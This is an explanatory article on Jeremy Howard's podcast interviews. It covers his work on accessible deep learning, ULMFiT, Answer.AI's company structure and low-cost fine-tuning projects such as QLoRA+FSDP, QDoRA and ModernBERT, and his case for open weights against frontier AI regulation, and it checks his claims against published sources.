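# Jeremy Howard's podcast interviews on Answer.AI, open models and AI regulation

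## Howard's case for accessible AI before Answer.AI, to October 2023

Jeremy Howard is an Australian data scientist and entrepreneur who has spent about a decade trying to get deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, into the hands of people who are not specialists. In 2016 he and the mathematician Rachel Thomas, his wife, founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning free of charge and writes free software for it. In December 2023 he launched a research and development company, Answer.AI. Howard writes few formal papers, and he has set out much of what he thinks about access to AI, open models and regulation in long podcast interviews. The main ones are these, with each show's regular hosts:

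| Date | Podcast | Regular hosts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Latent Space | Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang ("Swyx") |
| May 2024 | Unsupervised Learning | Jacob Effron |
| August 2024 | Latent Space | Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang |
| May 2025 | The MAD Podcast | Matt Turck |
| March 2026 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Tim Scarfe |

All of them use a few technical terms. A neural network is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. In pre-training, a developer starts from random weights and trains the model on a huge general body of text, usually by making it predict the next word. Fine-tuning means training that finished model further on data for a particular task. Transfer learning is the broader idea of reusing what a model has learned from one task on another, so that the second task needs far less data and computing.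 A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. With transfer learning and open weights, someone with a single graphics card can get most of the benefit of a training run that only a large company could afford, and much of Howard's case rests on this.

### From insurance pricing to fast.ai

Howard joined the consultancy McKinsey at 19 and worked there 80 to 100 hours a week while taking a philosophy degree at the University of Melbourne. He later founded two companies, the email provider FastMail and Optimal Decisions, which calculated profit-maximising prices for insurers. In the October 2023 interview, Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning*, he said he thought somebody else would have built the email service and that the insurance work may have left the world slightly worse off.

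Howard then joined Kaggle, a platform where data scientists compete to solve prediction problems. He was its top-ranked competitor in 2010 and 2011 and became its president. One drug discovery contest there made a lasting impression on him because a team led by the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton won it in two weeks, though none of its members had a background in chemistry or biology. Howard then founded Enlitic, a company that applied deep learning to medical diagnosis, though he had no medical background.

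In *Launching fast.ai*, Howard (2016) explained why he left Enlitic after two years. He argued that four billion people had no access to modern diagnostics and that training enough doctors would take about 300 years. Deep learning could close the gap, but building a model was still slow manual work, and even the best practitioners could not tell until the end whether it had succeeded. He wanted to give the technology to domain experts such as doctors and agronomists, who know which problems matter in their field and have the data needed to solve them. fast.ai would train more people, automate the tools, build software that showed what was happening during training, and make example applications in neglected areas.

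By 2023 Howard also gave a more political motive. He told Latent Space that he and Thomas had seen a "pretty dystopian" future if a small elite controlled the world's most powerful technology. He thought that future was still likely, but a little less so because of their work. By then, people had watched the fast.ai courses more than six million times.

### Transfer learning and ULMFiT

Around 2015, Howard and Thomas asked why deep learning was so hard to get into. They found that practitioners didn't publish their tricks, there was little software, and good results took a lot of data and computing. Transfer learning reduced the data and computing needed, because an image model that already detects edges, corners and textures needs only a little more training to classify a new kind of picture. fast.ai taught transfer learning in its first lesson, while other courses rarely mentioned it.

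Hardly anyone did the same with text. Howard's reason for thinking it would work went back to his philosophy degree and John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions perfectly by following rules. Searle used it to argue against machine understanding, but Howard concluded that a system which answers well enough is intelligent for all practical purposes. He wondered whether a neural network could learn to answer that well from enough text. To reliably fill in the name in a sentence about a law that a US president signed in 2016, for example, a model has to encode something about presidents, dates and laws. Training it to finish millions of such sentences should build up capabilities that fine-tuning can then put to other uses. His friends in language research told him flatly that it would fail.

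Howard says the method worked within hours of his first attempt. Howard and Ruder (2018) published the three-step method as ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*.

1. Pre-train a language model on general text. They used a three-layer recurrent network, which Latent Space put at 24 million parameters (weights), and a corpus of 28,595 Wikipedia articles, or 103 million words. Howard remembered the corpus in 2023 as the whole of Wikipedia, but it was a small part.
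2. Fine-tune the language model on text from the target task, for example film reviews. The model still only predicts words, so nobody has to label anything.
3. Add two new layers and fine-tune the result as a classifier, on examples that people have labelled.

If fine-tuning in the last step is too aggressive, it erases what the model learned in pre-training, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Howard and Ruder guarded against it by training the lower layers more slowly (each at the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6), by raising the overall learning rate briefly and then letting it decay, and by unfreezing the layers one at a time from the top. They reduced the error rate on the IMDb film review test to 4.6%, from 5.9% for the best earlier systems, and cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of their six datasets. ULMFiT also needed far fewer labelled examples, which matters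 more for access because labelling takes expert time, and small organisations have little of it. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many, and on a hundred times as many if it also had 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

Howard said in the interview that everybody still uses his recipe. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on instructions at step two and on human ratings of answers (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback) at step three. That is a fair outline of the lineage, though he was not quite first. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had fine-tuned a language model in 2015, but Howard and Ruder pointed out that Dai and Le needed millions of documents from the target domain. Howard also recalled Alec Radford, who built the first GPT at OpenAI, saying he had not expected general pre-training to work until he read about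 ULMFiT. One of the hosts then read out Radford's 2018 announcement of GPT, which lists ULMFiT among its inspirations.

### The DAWNBench contest

Even if transfer learning lets people avoid most of the computing, those who do need to train a large model might have to buy from a large technology company. Howard told a story about this worry involving DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest that ranked entries by the time and money they took to train a model to a fixed accuracy. Ten days before the deadline, he heard that Google had assembled a big team to win with its own chips, TPUs, and he feared everyone would conclude that serious deep learning required Google. He gathered some students and, he said, "we ended up winning".

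The official results are more mixed. On ImageNet, a set of over a million images, DAWNBench ranked fast.ai fourth for speed, at 2 hours 57 minutes on one rented Amazon machine with eight Nvidia chips. The winning entry took 31 minutes on half a "pod" of TPUs. fast.ai came third on cost, at $72.40 against $49.30 for the winner. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, objected that the organisers had counted list prices and that his team had paid about $25 by renting spare capacity. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image set, fast.ai won on both speed and cost, with one run that took under three minutes and another that cost 26 cents.

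The stronger evidence came four months later, in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*. Howard (2018) acknowledged that Google had won the ImageNet speed category in April, but reported that he and two colleagues had since beaten its time by 40%, using 128 Nvidia chips on Amazon's public cloud against Google's 128 TPUs. He put the cost at around $40, while DAWNBench lists the run at $118.07. The gain came largely from the team's method. They trained on small images first and larger ones later, and stopped cropping rectangular photographs into squares, which alone gave a 23% speed-up.

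Howard was right that nobody needed Google's hardware, though in 2023 he made the victory sound more clear-cut than it was. It is less clear that small teams could stay ahead. By March 2020 Alibaba held the record with a run that took 2 minutes 38 seconds and cost $14.42, which made the training far cheaper for everyone.

### Why he called his own method wrong

Fine-tuning had finally become popular by October 2023, but Howard said in the interview that month that the three-step approach was a mistake. He had designed it for narrow final tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, so it didn't matter if the model lost other abilities. Developers were now using the same steps to build general assistants, where any lost ability is a problem.

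His main example was Code Llama, which Meta made by training its general model Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens (word fragments), mostly of program code. Howard said it had become good at coding and bad at everything else, because only about 0.3% of the added training was on anything other than code. He had hoped at least half would be on other material.

Howard was right that Code Llama lost general ability, but he gave the wrong figure for its training data. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) gives the mix as 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary language. *LLaMA Pro* (2024), by researchers at Tencent and in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing, compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects where guessing earns 25%, Llama 2 scored 46.9 and Code Llama 31.1. On a test of writing Python programs,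 Llama 2 scored 13.1 and Code Llama 33.5. The problem looks harder than Howard described, since including 7% ordinary language did not prevent the loss. The learning rate may also have contributed, because Rozière and colleagues kept the rate from the original pre-training instead of lowering it, as is usual in fine-tuning.

Howard's remedy was to drop the idea of fine-tuning and do only what he called continued pre-training. From the start, the developer includes every kind of data the model will need, including instructions, exercises and code as well as general documents. As training goes on, the developer shifts the mix towards better material and the intended uses, but never removes any type of data entirely. Howard would let a model forget only badly written text. He thought this approach would also remove much of the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that developers report after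 training a model to be helpful and safe. He offered less evidence for this, mainly reports from Microsoft researchers that an earlier, less aligned GPT-4 had performed better.

*LLaMA Pro* limited forgetting in another way, by freezing all of Llama 2's existing layers, inserting eight new blocks and training only those on code and mathematics. The resulting model scored 47.9 on MMLU, slightly above the original, and 28.7 on the Python test. It was somewhat weaker at coding than Code Llama but kept its general knowledge, even though the new training data contained no general text.

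### Fine-tuning since 2023

Developers have since moved much of the way towards Howard's approach. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, described an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning as widespread in leading systems. During this stage, according to *ReMiT* (2026), the data shifts from general web text towards a higher-quality mixture with more code, science and reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines the stage by its use of specialised and instruction-style data while "maintaining a mixture with general pretraining data", a condition very close to Howard's rule.

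They have not, however, abolished the stages. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a review from October 2026, still treats pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as distinct steps. Howard's insight about data has held up better than his claim that there is no such thing as fine-tuning.

Howard also complained that people who use models neglected fine-tuning in favour of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and pastes the best-matching passages into the prompt. He called RAG an inefficient hack. For example, a search of research papers for all the ways to make models run faster finds a review article that uses similar words and misses the dozens of papers that each describe one way. Fine-tuning would put the material into the model's weights, and retrieval could then work on top. He had needed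 only 15 minutes on one graphics chip to fine-tune a base model to write database queries. He expected small models tuned this way to handle much of the repetitive processing in ordinary businesses. The work on mid-training does not settle that point, because it concerns the companies that build models, not the businesses that adapt them.

### What nobody knew, and what Howard believed anyway

Howard had firm opinions but was open about what he didn't know. "I still don't know how to fine tune language models properly," he said, adding that he had met nobody who did. He and a colleague, Jono Whitaker, had recently noticed that a model's error dropped abruptly each time training began another pass through the same data. In thirty years he had seen that only when there was a bug, but other people dismissed it as normal. The pair's experiments were consistent with the model having memorised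 examples after seeing them once, but Howard could not say whether this was harmful or useful. He compared the field to computer vision in 2013. Language models had become valuable so suddenly that everyone rushed to build what already worked, which he considered economically rational, and left the basic questions for later.

Howard had a high estimate of what AI could already do. He recalled predicting in a 2014 talk that within five years computers might be better than most people at most tasks, and said this "might be almost true now" for tasks that are not physical. His original forecast was bolder than the one he remembered, and less accurate. According to Amara's transcript of the talk, *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn*, he told the audience that in five years computers would be "off this chart", referring to a chart that compared human and machine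 ability.

Howard's weakest claim in the interview was second-hand. Someone had messaged him that 6,000 lines of Python for prompting GPT-4 had got it to play chess at an Elo rating of 3,400, close to that of the best chess engine. Howard said this "might" be true and cited it as proof that nobody yet knew what the models could do. Nobody appears to have substantiated the claim. Weeks earlier, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had found that GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making illegal moves, although another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, could beat him.

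Howard had a point about prompting. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) later highlighted experiments in which three worked examples in the prompt greatly improved a language model's chess. He also quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated 1,800 or higher, so the model had some skill that a prompt could draw out. But 1,800 is far below 3,400, and 6,000 lines of code could easily include an ordinary chess program that chooses the moves.

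At the end, the hosts asked for one idea that listeners should remember, and Howard returned to an argument he had made at length in an essay that July. He said people can respond to a powerful new technology by worrying about what bad people would do with it, or by thinking of how many would use it to improve other people's lives. He saw the same dispute in the history of writing, the printing press and education, where some wanted an elite to hold the power and others trusted humanity on the whole. He sided firmly with the second group, and thought that giving ordinary people access to AI would make society safer as well as richer in ideas. He said "all bets are off" if a trusted few locked it down instead.

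## Answer.AI's mission, company structure and low-cost models, December 2023 to 2024

Two months after that interview, Howard started a company to put these ideas into practice. He announced Answer.AI on 12 December in *A new old kind of R&D lab* (Howard, 2023), together with Eric Ries, who created the Lean Startup movement and the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which requires listed companies to work towards long-term value. The venture capital firm Decibel invested $10 million. Alessio Fanelli, one of the two Latent Space hosts, is a partner at Decibel, and Howard addressed him on air as one of Answer.AI's first investors, so the August 2024 interview is a friendly conversation between a founder and a backer.

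Howard modeled Answer.AI on Thomas Edison's 1876 laboratory. Michael Faraday had shown how to harness electricity 45 years earlier, but it was still unclear what people could make with it, and Edison's laboratory worked on the science and the applications together. Howard thought AI had reached a similar point. Answer.AI would look for good uses of existing models and take on problems that the big labs might consider too small, rather than try to build artificial general intelligence like OpenAI and Anthropic.

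Ries argued that most people have research and development in the wrong order, because they expect researchers to discover something and developers to turn it into a product. He thought this produced a lot of bad research, since people find out which questions are worth answering by trying to build something useful. Answer.AI had the same mission as fast.ai but meant to earn money and reinvest it. Howard admitted in the launch post that "we don't actually know what we're doing".

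### Twelve people and no managers

In *AI Magic*, Latent Space's August 2024 interview, Howard said he wanted to create thousands of commercially successful products with about 12 people. Nobody at the company manages anybody, even Howard cannot tell colleagues what to work on, and no meetings are compulsory. Shared beliefs hold the group together: AI costs too much and is too complicated, companies build too many "vanity" foundation models when they could fine-tune existing ones, and centralisation is dangerous.

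Howard's best example was a project called BERT24. A new channel appeared on the company's chat server, full of well-known outside researchers discussing a successor to BERT, a language model from 2018. Ben Clavié, a search specialist at Answer.AI, had recruited them without telling Howard.

This worked well for choosing research projects, but Howard had picked an unusual group. He already knew nearly everyone he hired, many of them from the fast.ai community, and he preferred people who had succeeded without the usual credentials. The company also relied heavily on people outside it, including on its two best-known technical projects. It is hard to tell from this whether 12 people could maintain thousands of products for paying customers.

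### Why Howard distrusted ordinary companies

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within a week. Howard told Latent Space that in a video interview two days before the dismissal, he had predicted that OpenAI's structure would fall apart. A non-profit board nominally controlled a commercial company whose staff held the equivalent of stock options. If the board put safety ahead of profit, it would reduce the expected wealth of nearly everyone who had to carry out its decision. Howard thought the board members, whom he described as academics and true believers, had underestimated how strongly large sums of money motivate people.

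The crisis confirmed Howard's prediction, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation that money motivated the staff. They might also have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had acted badly. Howard offered no evidence to distinguish those motives from money.

Howard thought the problem went well beyond OpenAI, because companies are "sociopathic by design" and can keep doing something that everyone in charge dislikes. Chief executives of large companies had told him they wished their company would stop doing something, but believed the board would replace them if they stopped it. The board, in turn, believed that shareholders would sue if it allowed profits to fall.

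Answer.AI's founders tried to prevent this with two legal devices. In the second funding round, all investors invested through a single vehicle and agreed to vote according to long-term value principles. Howard wanted this in writing because investors agree with such principles in general, then change their minds when a decision will cost them money. The company also became a public benefit corporation, which took about one paragraph in its corporate documents. Its stated benefit is to maximise the good that AI does for society.

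Howard explained the value of that paragraph with an example from Ries. Suppose the tobacco company Philip Morris offered to buy Answer.AI for 50% more than its market value, intending to use its technology to sell cigarettes to children. An ordinary company, Howard said, would "have to say yes", while a public benefit corporation could refuse. A moment earlier he had said, more cautiously, that directors who refuse are "not necessarily" meeting their duties to shareholders. The cautious version is safer and is enough for his argument. If refusing exposes directors to a lawsuit, a charter that protects them is useful even where the law does not force them to sell.

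The charter protects directors and the voting terms bind investors, but neither addresses the weakness Howard had identified at OpenAI, which was that employees' pay depended on profit.

His view of companies is also hard to reconcile with the launch post, which claimed that over a long enough period, maximising shareholder value and maximising social benefit are "entirely aligned". A tobacco company can profit from cigarettes for decades, so Ries's example is not just about short-term thinking, and patient investors would not be enough to prevent the harm. Later in the same post, Howard made the weaker claim that profit and social benefit "can be" aligned, which fits much better with a company that needs a special charter to keep them aligned.

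### Why a tenfold cost cut matters

According to TubeGraph's machine-written summary of the May 2024 interview, Howard and Ries wanted to cut the cost of building and running AI tenfold, work that larger labs obsessed with performance tended to find tedious. They argued that a cut of that size makes a difference in kind, because it allows uses that limited electricity, memory chips or physical space had made impossible.

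Their most ambitious example was continuous fine-tuning. Models forget earlier conversations, but if training became cheap enough, each person could have an AI agent that kept learning from its work with them. They were most interested in law and education, which cheap legal advice and individual teaching could change. Rich people and organisations can use the legal system against those who can't afford a good lawyer, and schools send students down much the same path whatever their interests.

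This argument about what low prices would allow is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the products would be good enough. A cheap legal adviser that makes serious mistakes could leave a poor client worse off. Answer.AI's early technical work tested only the claim about cost.

### Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model at home

Answer.AI's first project, which it announced in *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), exploited an oddity in the market for graphics chips. Gaming cards were nearly as fast as data-centre cards that cost over ten times as much, but had at most 24 GB of memory, against 80 GB. A desktop computer with two gaming cards cost under $10,000, while a machine with four of Nvidia's H100 data-centre cards cost around $150,000. The largest open models did not fit on gaming cards:

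| Step | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Store the weights at 16 bits each | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Quantise them to 4 bits each | 70 billion × 0.5 bytes | 35 GB |
| Split them across two cards | 35 GB ÷ 2 | 17.5 GB per card |
| Space left on each card | 24 GB − 17.5 GB | 6.5 GB |

Quantised weights are hard to train because training changes each weight by tiny amounts, and a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, too few to represent such small changes. Tim Dettmers at the University of Washington and his colleagues had solved this with QLoRA, which freezes the quantised weights and trains only an adapter alongside them. The adapter for a frozen weight matrix W consists of two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 64, in which A and B are each 64 numbers wide on their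 short side, adds only 524,288, or about 3%.

QLoRA alone still left 35 GB of weights, too much for one gaming card. Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a software library from Meta, splits each layer across two or more cards so that they can work at the same time. With the simpler method of putting half of the layers on each of two cards, one card sits idle while the other works. To run a layer under FSDP, each card collects the pieces it lacks, processes its own training examples and then deletes those pieces. It fetches the next layer while running the current one, so little time is wasted.

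QLoRA and FSDP did not work together, and most of the project consisted of finding out why. For example, FSDP could split only floating-point numbers, but most quantisation libraries stored weights as integers. *Enabling 70B Finetuning on Consumer GPUs* (Warner, Whitaker and Turgutlu, 2024) describes how the team got round this by labelling the same bits as floating-point numbers. One library also quantised the weights again each time they returned to a graphics card, which turned the trained model into random numbers. Howard told Latent Space that the work was "extremely unpleasant" and largely janitorial. It suited Answer.AI because academics would struggle to publish it and the big labs already owned expensive cards.

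The 6.5 GB left on each card also has to hold the adapters, the activations (the intermediate results of each layer) and the records the training algorithm keeps. *Benchmarking QLoRA+FSDP* (Whitaker, Warner and Turgutlu, 2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model, which should have needed about 1.75 GB per card, took 3.72 GiB once loaded and peaked at 4.98 GiB during training (a GiB is 7% larger than a GB).

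For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team therefore kept the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copied each layer to the cards when needed. Peak memory use fell to 14.92 GiB per card, but the computer needed just over 128 GB of ordinary memory to start and about 110 GB while training. Whitaker's own machine had 128 GB and crashed until he let it use 10 GB of disk space as extra memory. The announcement's description of "a regular desktop computer" understated how much memory the machine needed.

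The test used 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens each. It took 3 hours 17 minutes on two RTX 3090 cards and 1 hour 13 minutes on two newer RTX 4090s. Whitaker and colleagues priced the same job on rented machines at between about $2.40 and $5.20, with eight data-centre cards finishing it in 11 minutes for around $3. Owning gaming cards therefore saved little on a single job. The project was most useful to people who already had the cards or wanted to keep the work on their own machines.

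The word "train" in the announcement was also easy to misread. Willison pointed out that week that the project was about fine-tuning an existing model, not necessarily training one from scratch. Two RTX 4090s processed about 480 tokens a second, so they would need roughly a thousand years for a single pass through the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3. Home users could adapt a large model, but they still depended on a rich company to make one and publish its weights.

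The fine-tuning tool Axolotl soon included the method, and Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* directs users who want to combine FSDP and QLoRA to Answer.AI's code and announcement.

### From QLoRA to QDoRA

An adapter saves memory but does not always match full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Kerem Turgutlu, a former student of Howard's, decided within weeks to replace LoRA with a newer method, DoRA. Researchers had noticed that LoRA tends to change the size and direction of a weight matrix's columns together, while full fine-tuning changes them independently. DoRA separates the two by computing with m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖, where the fraction gives each column's direction and m is a trainable list of the columns' sizes. QDoRA applies DoRA to a quantised model.

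Turgutlu (2024), in *Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA*, compared the methods by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of 500 unseen problems that each version answered correctly:

| Method | 10,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Quantised LLaMA Pro | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantisation | 14.0 | 16.8 |
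| QDoRA | 17.6 | 31.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.2 | 26.0 |

Without any training, the model got 6.8% right, or 8% with five worked examples in the prompt.

Howard wrote in an introduction to the post that QDoRA was as accurate as full training for continued pre-training. He expected developers to use it with Llama 3 to make models that were better for their tasks than anything available, free or paid. The evidence was much narrower, since the team had tested QDoRA only on fine-tuning, according to a footnote, and its lead over full fine-tuning was 26 answers out of 500 on one kind of problem. Turgutlu also used the same settings for every method, which can accidentally favour one of them, and he expected full fine-tuning to perform best after more careful tuning. QDoRA's large lead over QLoRA is more impressive, though it comes from the same untuned test.

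A model that is cheap to train also has to be cheap to run. Howard said in August that people should stop distributing whole fine-tuned models and share only small adapters, which others could use with a quantised model they had already downloaded. He expected this to be faster. In Turgutlu's tests that April, it had been far slower because the software for running adapters this way was immature. One card handled 15 requests a minute with the adapter kept separate and 194 when Turgutlu merged it into the model and quantised the result. Howard said the company was still working towards using separate adapters.

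### The case for encoders and ModernBERT

Howard also thought the industry had neglected encoders, a cheaper kind of model than the decoders behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A decoder produces text one token at a time, basing each one only on those before it. An encoder such as BERT reads a passage in both directions at once and turns it into a list of numbers, which other software can use to classify the passage or find similar ones. Howard argued that a decoder makes little sense for tasks that don't require new text, such as sorting messages or detecting spam. He acknowledged that decoders could compete with encoders at such tasks, but only if they were far larger, and he attributed even that to the greater time and money developers had spent on decoders.

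BERT24 became ModernBERT, which Answer.AI and the French company LightOn released in December 2024. The announcement, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), cited the FineWeb-Edu project, which had used a BERT-type model to pick out good educational text from 15 trillion tokens for about $60,000. Running the same text through Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash would have cost over $1 million. Encoders like these also do the searching in many RAG systems, so Answer.AI was now improving a central part of a method Howard had called an inefficient hack in 2023.

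*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The model comes in two sizes, with 149 million and 395 million parameters, and both can read 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512. Every third layer compares all the tokens with one another, while the other layers compare each token only with those in a 128-token window around it. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this cuts the comparisons in a windowed layer by a factor of about 64. The team also avoided computation on the blank tokens that other encoders use to pad short texts to the length of long ones, and chose layer sizes that ran well on common graphics cards, including the RTX 3090 and 4090.

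The developers trained both models on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English web text, code and scientific writing, teaching them to fill in hidden words. Towards the end, they gave more weight to better sources, much as Howard had recommended in 2023. He had said in August that the idea of starting from random weights offended him, and had encouraged the group to consider building on the encoder of an existing model called T5. The developers still started the smaller ModernBERT from random weights, and started the larger one from the smaller. LightOn sponsored the computing, so Answer.AI did not build the models on its own small budget.

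ModernBERT beat BERT in every category of test. The smaller version scored 88.4 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 84.7 for BERT and 88.1 for DeBERTaV3, the previous leader. The larger version scored 90.4, slightly below DeBERTaV3's 91.4. On long documents, the smaller version ran 2.65 times as fast as the next-fastest model on a single RTX 4090. It was worse than GTE-en-MLM, a competing model, at finding long documents when it had to compress each into one list of numbers and had no extra training for the task, scoring 27.4 against 34.3.

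The comparison with DeBERTaV3 mixed the effects of a new design with those of new data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, separated them by training a French ModernBERT on the same text as an existing French DeBERTaV3. DeBERTaV3 scored higher on all their tasks, including question answering (83.0 against 81.3). ModernBERT was also less stable during fine-tuning, and some runs failed. But it processed a trillion tokens in 1,300 H100 hours, while the DeBERTaV3 model took about 2,700 to process roughly a quarter as many. Better data therefore probably explains much of ModernBERT's improvement in accuracy, but its speed advantage is real and matters more for Howard's argument about cost.

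Other researchers have built a good deal on ModernBERT. *moBERTo* (2026) adapts it to Portuguese, and *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) lists several search models based on it, including IBM's second Granite series. *ModernELECTRA* (November 2026) still compares a new encoder with it. However, *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) uses it as the main example of a modern encoder that does worse than older ones at a type of search based on weighted words, and tries to fix this by giving it BERT's vocabulary.

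The developers expected ModernBERT to become the new standard, but it has not replaced BERT as widely as they expected. In September 2026, Hugging Face listed 4.7 million downloads for *ModernBERT-base*, the smaller version, compared with 68 million a month for BERT when ModernBERT came out.

### Progress towards thousands of products

In its launch post, Answer.AI had promised practical products for end users. By August 2024 it had released a lot for a company of its size, but Latent Space's partial list consisted of tools and models for developers. Besides the fine-tuning projects, the list included two search models, a library for programming graphics chips and another for using Anthropic's Claude. ModernBERT is also a model for developers.

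Howard started with tools because a dozen people could maintain thousands of applications only if each took very little work. He also thought building a web application had become harder since the 1990s, when a beginner could put a 25-line script on a server and share the link. So he had written FastHTML, which lets a programmer create a complete web application in a single Python file, and was working on a way of writing software with AI that he called dialogue engineering. The legal and educational products he and Ries had discussed in May were not on the list.

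## Open weights and regulation: the argument of 2023 and 2024

Answer.AI's cheap fine-tuning only worked if richer companies kept publishing the weights of large models. Five months before he started the company, Howard had argued against proposals that might have stopped them. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), dated 10 July, responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published that month. The white paper proposed safety standards for "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that might have dangerous capabilities, and a regulator that could punish violations or license developers. Howard's essay began as a critical review of a draft of the white paper, and Yo Shavit, one of the paper's co-authors, helped him strengthen it.

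Howard used "Dislightenment" to mean a retreat from the Enlightenment idea that a society can trust ordinary people with education, votes and technology. He had the same idea in mind in October 2023 when he warned against letting a trusted few lock AI down.

### The argument step by step

Howard made much the same case in the May 2024 Unsupervised Learning interview, according to TubeGraph's summary. Together, the essay and the interview give this argument:

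1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless. Howard compared models to computers and pens, which anyone can use to write a blackmail note. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model to do whatever they like.
2. A legal duty to guarantee safety therefore stops developers from publishing weights. They can only offer a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, and control what people do with it.
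3. People with full access gain power over everyone else. They can fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
4. People who want power will go after that access. Some will steal the weights or bribe employees. Others will spend the $100 million or so that Howard thought a leading model cost, or work their way into the companies and government departments in charge.
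5. Defenders lose tools. Independent researchers can't examine the best models, or use them freely to improve computer security and develop vaccines.

Howard concluded that rules meant to protect society could leave it at the mercy of a few groups more powerful than any state, and that this might be irreversible.

He said explicitly that this depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If progress levelled off, he wrote, licensing would be unnecessary and might help established companies, but "we can live with that". He aimed the argument at people who expect AI to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It is in tension with another part of the essay, where he said there was no need to rush and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. If that forecast is right, the concentration of power he feared is about as unlikely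 as the catastrophe.

Steps 3 and 4 are also in tension. If weights are as easy to steal as Howard said, many people will end up with them and power will not stay concentrated. His own list of the "haves" included people who download stolen weights from darknet sites. The argument is stronger as a claim that large companies, governments and criminals would have the best models while law-abiding people would not.

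### What Howard wanted instead

Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with models, especially in high-risk areas such as medicine, and leave training and publication alone. Someone who causes harm with a general-purpose tool would be liable, and the toolmaker usually would not.

He also favoured disclosure. Developers would describe how they built their datasets and models, much as food companies print nutrition labels. Organisations would have to report when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and the riskiest connections would need an audit beforehand.

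His third proposal was to secure the infrastructure. If criminals could make a dangerous pathogen on a benchtop DNA printer, for example, governments should secure the printers. Howard admitted this would be a big job, but thought it smaller and less invasive than controlling every computer that could be used to train a model. He argued that limits on training would eventually require such control, because gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards to train one. That is possible in principle, but the pool would have to be huge and work well over ordinary internet connections.

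In the interview, Ries added that many useful products need only small, fine-tuned models, which he considered safer by definition. If developers could get only the largest models, he argued, they would use those in real systems and more would go wrong. This is a good reason to keep small models available, but few people were proposing to restrict them.

### Objections and replies

Critics can accept step 1 and draw the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can make a model safe once its weights are public, developers should keep dangerous models closed. A company can repair or withdraw an online service but can't recall weights it has published. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until "safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

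Howard's comparison with pens doesn't address part of this worry, because a pen doesn't supply the knowledge needed to make a weapon. In 2024 he listed writing, printing, computers, the internet and encryption as technologies that people had wanted to restrict and that turned out well, but he left out nuclear weapons, which governments still restrict for good reason.

Howard replied that bad rules can also be very hard to undo, especially when someone profits from them, and quoted a comparison with leaded petrol, which took decades to remove. But a legislature can at least repeal a law. The two risks are comparable only if regulation makes a few companies powerful enough to block repeal, as Howard feared.

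Publishing weights would still leave power unequal, because a company with a huge data centre can run far more copies of an open model than a small charity can. Howard pointed out that Google's data, chips and data centres already gave it an advantage without any licensing law. Openness mainly prevents exclusive control of a model. Theft also differs from publication, since a stolen copy may stay with one government or gang while published weights reach everyone at once. Howard had no estimate of how often theft would succeed against good security.

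How much open models help defenders probably depends on the field. A software company can release a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to test and distribute. Companies with closed models can also give selected researchers special access. Howard answered that good safety research needs the weights themselves, and that society is safer when many kinds of experts can look for threats than when only a handful of employees can.

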